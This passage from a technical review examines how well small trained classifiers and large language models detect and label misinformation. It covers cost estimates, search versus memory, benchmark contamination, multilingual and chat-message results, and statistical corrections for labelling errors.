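Translation can remove clues such as slang or puns. One check is to translate the Portuguese versions back into German and test the detector on those. If F1 also falls to about 0.64, bad translation is a more likely cause than a weak encoder. *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* (2026) similarly compares a language model's results on the same articles in the original language and in English translation. It has 32 to 35 articles in each of four languages, so only a large difference would be convincing.

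Differences in labelling rules should be checked separately. German and Brazilian annotators could label the same 200 translated posts, each group following its usual rules. If they disagreed on 15% of the posts, a similar share of the detector's apparent errors on Brazilian posts might come from the rules rather than the detector. With 200 posts, the disagreement rate could be estimated to within about five percentage points.

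## Large language models as detectors and as labellers

A large language model such as GPT-5.2 can judge a message from a plain-language instruction, without labelled examples. If it did this well and cheaply enough, nobody would have to collect training data for misinformation detectors. On some tests, the best models already match or beat small trained classifiers. But researchers still need labelled messages to measure how often a model is wrong, and the models cost too much to run on the largest collections.

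### From memory or with a search

In the simpler set-up, the prompt contains the message and a question such as "Is this misinformation?", and the model answers using only what it learned in training. The training data doesn't include this week's water tests, so the answer can only reflect how plausible the Northside Alert post sounds. In the other set-up, the model can search the web before answering. It writes a query about the town's water, reads the pages it finds, perhaps searches again, and then gives a verdict with reasons.

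Reading web pages is expensive because providers charge by the token. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, lists GPT-5.5 at $5 per million tokens read and $30 per million tokens written. The table uses these prices and assumes that a verdict from memory takes roughly 200 tokens read and five written, and a verdict with a search roughly 10,000 read and 500 written. It also assumes that the small classifier processes 1,000 messages a second on a graphics card that rents for $3 an hour.

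| | Small trained classifier | Language model, from memory | Language model, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled examples for training | hundreds or thousands | none, or a handful | none |
| Time per message | about a millisecond | about a second | many seconds |
| Cost per million messages | $1 | $1,150 | $65,000, plus search fees |
| Cost for all of TeraGram | $5,000 | $6.8 million | $390 million |

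Judging each distinct text only once would nearly halve the TeraGram figures, and smaller language models are cheaper, but no plausible change in the assumptions would close the gap between the columns.

### GPT-4 and the answers marked wrong

Thibault and colleagues tried both set-ups with a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 on 24 datasets. These are some of the F1 scores, which are now of historical interest:

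| Dataset | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|
| IFND | 42.0% | 56.5% |
| Snopes Fact-news | 81.4% | 90.6% |
| LIAR-New | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| LIAR | 50.7% | 44.8% |
| Rumors | 80.7% | 69.5% |
| PubHealthTab | 49.3% | 30.8% |

Search raised the score on 14 datasets and lowered it on ten, for an average loss of 0.4 percentage points. On Twitter15, GPT-4 scored 66.5% from memory, below the 85.6% that a program can reach using only the date. GPT-4 wasn't trained on that dataset's labels, so it had little chance to learn the date shortcut, and its lower score is more realistic.

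Two people then read the search version's explanations for answers that did not match the label. On LIAR-New, 55 of 100 such answers had valid reasoning and 30 did not. On MM-COVID, the reasoning was valid for 39 of 70. In one FEVER case, GPT-4 objected to the claim that Vietnam is a place, on the grounds that it is a country. In a LIAR-New case, PolitiFact had rated a statement false because it came with a fake video, but the dataset kept only the statement, which was true on its own.

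A label records a fact-checker's verdict on a claim in its original setting. A language model that sees only part of that setting can reach a different verdict for good reasons, but its answer is still scored as an error. A classifier trained on the same dataset learns to reproduce such labels, which gives it an unfair advantage over the language model. If 70 of every 100 answers from the language model match the label and 55% of the other 30 are well reasoned, about 86 of the 100 are defensible.

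That figure is too favourable, though. The two reviewers initially agreed on only 60% of the explanations from LIAR-New, and valid reasoning does not always lead to a useful verdict. A moderator would want to flag the post with the fake video, whatever the sentence means on its own.

Scoring the explanations automatically also has problems. Thibault's team had GPT-4 check each explanation for contradictions with the fact-checking article, and its verdicts agreed with the reviewers' 68% of the time, even with the cut-off that suited those data best. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, Shah (2026) gave models deliberately corrupted evidence. The accuracy of their verdicts fell faster than the scores another language model gave their reasoning. A language model can evidently give a high score to a good argument for the wrong answer, so people should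 read at least a sample of the explanations.

### When the search finds the fact-check

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims, using PolitiFact's six ratings. Without search, the standard models had a macro F1 of about 0.1 to 0.3, and models that reason at length before answering did little better. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article about the claim.

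The models did best when given summaries of PolitiFact articles, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. However, each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results 96% of the time. The model mostly had to recognise the matching summary and copy its verdict. Like the X-Fact results with longer passages, this score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do on claims that nobody has checked.

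### Claims newer than the model

A model's training data may also include fact-checks of the claims it is tested on, as Thibault and colleagues warn about their own results. To reduce this risk, researchers test a model on claims published after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data end.

Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VeriTaS*, collect 1,000 claims from each quarter, many with images or video. A model rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (sound), with 0 for "not enough information". The squared error is 0 for a perfect rating, 1 for answering 0 when the right answer is 1 or −1, and 4 for a complete reversal. When the models search, the test excludes pages published after the claim. These are the results for claims from January to March 2026, which are newer than the training data of every model tested:

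| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search | Error with search, English | Error with search, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2% | 89.6% | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4% | 90.5% | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 82.9% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0% | 77.1% | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 77.2% | 87.2% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, from 2024 | 45.3% | 59.6% | 0.99 | 0.77 |

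GPT-5.2 scored only 42% from memory, but most of its misses were probably cautious answers. Its average error was 0.70, compared with about 2.3 if it had reversed the verdict on every claim it missed. "Not enough information" is often the right answer for a claim about events after the model's training.

No model got its average error down to the 0.1 that Rothermel and colleagues consider acceptable. *M-GATE* already lists successors to these models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, so the scores are not a limit on what models can do now.

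Gemini 3 Flash judged 81% of new claims correctly without searching, which is odd. One possible reason is that careful wording gave away the true claims, which made up half the test. Fact-checkers publish so few true claims that language models wrote nearly all of these, as corrections of false claims. But the tested models made larger errors on the true claims than on the false ones, which counts against this explanation.

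Another reason is that a new claim can depend on old facts. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 901 English claims from the last quarter of 2025 for *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?*. They asked each model to write a fact-check from memory, then compared the evidence in it with that in the published article. By this measure, between 17% (GPT-5.2) and 29% (Qwen 3.5) of the claims were potentially answerable from memory. For example, anyone who knows Barron Trump's age and the minimum age for senators can easily doubt a rumour that he would run for the Senate in 2028.

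With web search, all six models did worse on the remaining claims. Gemini 3 Flash's macro F1 fell from 61.2% to 49.9%, but the smaller drops for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 could be due to chance. On the 154 claims that no model seemed able to answer from memory, DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best macro F1, at 55.9%. The best accuracy was 63.6%, lower than the 68.2% that always answering "refuted" would have achieved.

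He and colleagues treat the higher scores on familiar claims as inflation. This is only partly fair, because a detector in real use will also meet rumours that old facts can settle, and it can legitimately use what it already knows, such as a politician's age. The remaining claims may simply be harder. The search program, DEFAME, may also have made the models less accurate. In the *VeriTaS* test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average error of 0.28 with DEFAME and 0.18 with a plain search tool.

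### Chat messages and smaller languages

*Detecting Misinformation on Telegram Anti-vaccine Communities* (Cavalini, Donadia and colleagues, October 2024) was an early test of GPT-3.5 on Telegram data. Experts labelled 1,500 widely forwarded messages from Brazilian anti-vaccine chats, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on most of them. The model reached an F1 of 0.83 for detecting false messages, higher than two smaller models. But 58% of the messages were false, so flagging every message as false would score about 0.73, and the test set contained only about 150 messages.

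On the WhatsApp vaccine messages in WhaVax, GPT-5.1 nearly matched logistic regression, with a macro F1 of 0.786 against 0.791, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.780. The language models used eight labelled examples, while logistic regression used about 760. Not every large model can replace those 760 labels, since DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.744 and Qwen 3 scored only 0.383, which is lower than a program that never flags anything would score. Logistic regression also relied on a language model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen, for its embeddings. With embeddings from an older Portuguese model, it scored 0.747.

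*The Tag is the Signal* (Wang, Vu and Singhal, 2026) shows how much the comparison between large language models and trained detectors depends on the labels. It tested GPT-5.4-mini, without search, and several trained detectors against two sets of credibility labels for English-language Telegram messages. One set came from ratings of the sites that messages linked to, and the other from two people who read messages without links.

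| Detector | Macro F1, 65,933 messages with source-level labels | Macro F1, 1,252 messages labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.761 | 0.593 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.756 | 0.635 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.650 | 0.822 |
| Rhetorical tags | 0.821 | 0.912 |

GPT-5.4-mini came last on the source-level labels but easily beat the first two detectors on the human labels. Classifying a message by what it says will often give a different result from labelling it by the site it links to. The trained detectors also had far fewer examples in the human-label test, which probably accounts for some of the reversal. GPT-5.4-mini also needed some labels, which the team used to set the score above which a message counted as risky.

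None of these chat tests let the model search, and the WhatsApp messages date from 2023 or earlier. *VeriTaS* has newer claims and a search tool, but most of its claims come from Facebook and X. So it is still unknown how well a current model with search handles new rumours on Telegram or WhatsApp.

The small difference in Claude Opus 4.6's performance between English and other languages is encouraging, but it averages over dozens of languages. Hindi makes up 5.8% of *VeriTaS*, or about 58 claims a quarter, so an accuracy of 90% in Hindi would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Most languages have far fewer claims than Hindi.

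In *AfrIFact* (2026), a dataset in ten African languages and English, language models did not verify claims reliably in the African languages, and training on labelled examples raised accuracy by up to 26%. Shah found that misleading changes to the evidence cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, from 80% to 17% in English. Losses were larger in languages with less training data, but translating Greek and Romanian claims into English removed much of the difference. A search in a language with few reliable pages could therefore do more harm than one in English.

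### Letting a language model label the messages

A language model can also label part of a large collection, and a small detector can then learn from those labels and classify the rest. To measure the language model's errors, researchers have people label a random sample without seeing its answers, then compare the two sets of labels.

The accuracy of a language model's labels depends on what the model is given to read. In *VeriTaS*, four models read the published fact-check and converted its verdict into a rating. Their combined ratings fell into the same broad class as human ratings for 97.5% of 204 claims. GPT-5.1 labelled WhaVax messages without a fact-check, and its labels matched those of the medical specialists 79.8% of the time. The safest use of a language model may therefore be to compare a message with a fact-check and judge whether the message makes the claim that was checked.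 This could remove some of the false matches among the 742 labels of Kalkbrenner and colleagues.

The small detector inherits the errors. Let *r* and *f* again be recall and the false positive rate, here those of the language model, and let *p(x)* be the true probability that a message with features *x* is misinformation. If the errors are otherwise random, the probability that the model labels the message "misinformation" is

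$$f + (r-f)\,p(x)$$

This rises with *p(x)*, so a detector trained on enough such labels would still rank messages in the right order, but its probabilities would be wrong. For GPT-5.1 on WhaVax, *r* is 0.935 and *f* is 0.261, so the detector would report 50% for a message whose true probability is 35%. Raising the threshold would correct for this.

As with other weak labels, systematic errors are worse than random ones. Most models wrongly flagged angry political messages in WhaVax, such as the one about the Brussels riots, so a detector trained on their labels would learn to associate anger with misinformation.

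Wang's team tested how tagging errors affect a detector. In their best single detector, a fine-tuned language model tags each message for features such as its call to action, and logistic regression calculates a risk score from the tags rather than from the text. On 273 messages tagged by people, the language model's average F1 was 83.5%. When the team flipped 5% of the tag values at random, the detector's macro F1 fell from 0.821 to 0.786, and with 20% flipped it fell to 0.727. The decline is gradual, but random flips are the mildest kind of error, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform if tags were consistently wrong for one community.

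### Correcting a count for the model's errors

Language-model labels can also give an estimate of how common misinformation is, once researchers have corrected for the errors. If *b* is the true base rate, the model will flag a share *q* of all messages:

$$q = r\,b + f\,(1-b)$$

Solving for *b* gives

$$b = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

Suppose someone runs GPT-5.1 on all 80,257 vaccine messages from which dos Santos and colleagues drew their labelled sample, and it flags 40% of them. (The 40% is invented, but *r* and *f* are the published rates.) The corrected base rate is

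$$b = \frac{0.40-0.261}{0.935-0.261} \approx 0.21$$

The raw count of about 32,100 messages would have been almost double the corrected figure of 16,500. The corrected figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, nearly all of it because *f* was estimated from only 664 harmless messages. Having people label more messages would reduce that margin, but running the model on more messages would not.

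The correction works badly when misinformation is rare. At a base rate of 1%, GPT-5.1 would flag about 27% of messages, nearly all of them harmless, and the margin of error would be several times the base rate. A better method in that case is to have people check random samples of the flagged and unflagged messages from the same collection and weight the two results by group size.

The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of messages as those being studied. For example, a model might flag 40% of messages and find 93.5% of the misinformation both in groups run by doctors and in angry political groups, but wrongly flag 15% of harmless messages in the doctors' groups and 35% in the political ones. The corrected base rates of misinformation would then be 32% and 9%. A researcher who used one average error rate for both would wrongly conclude that misinformation was equally common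 in the two.

### What people still have to label

Labelled messages are becoming more important for testing than for training. One of the collections in *Zero-shot narrative detection in social messaging* has 1,600 labelled test tweets by diplomats in English and Spanish but only 102 labelled examples for development. Researchers needed the test labels to find that written descriptions of each narrative largely made up for the missing training data, and that giving the models a few examples often lowered accuracy.

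Test messages have to be recent and come from the languages and communities where someone wants to use the model. The Northside Alert post would be a good test case if its label came with the date, the name of the town and the water board's results, so a reviewer could judge the model's explanation as well as its answer.

Training data are still needed to build classifiers for cheap screening. A small classifier could screen all of TeraGram for about $5,000 and pass on the most suspicious 0.1%, about six million messages. A language model could classify those without web search for about $6,800, then use web search to check the 100,000 that matter most for about another $6,500. The whole process would cost less than $20,000.

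The small classifier in the first step is the weak point, because later steps cannot recover the messages it drops. If it passes on 60% of the misinformation and the language model recognises 93.5% of that, the system finds 56% overall. A better language model could raise this to 60% at most. Exceeding 60% would take a better classifier or a larger budget for the second step. Measuring the share of misinformation that the classifier passes on requires a random sample of messages, labelled by people, in each language.
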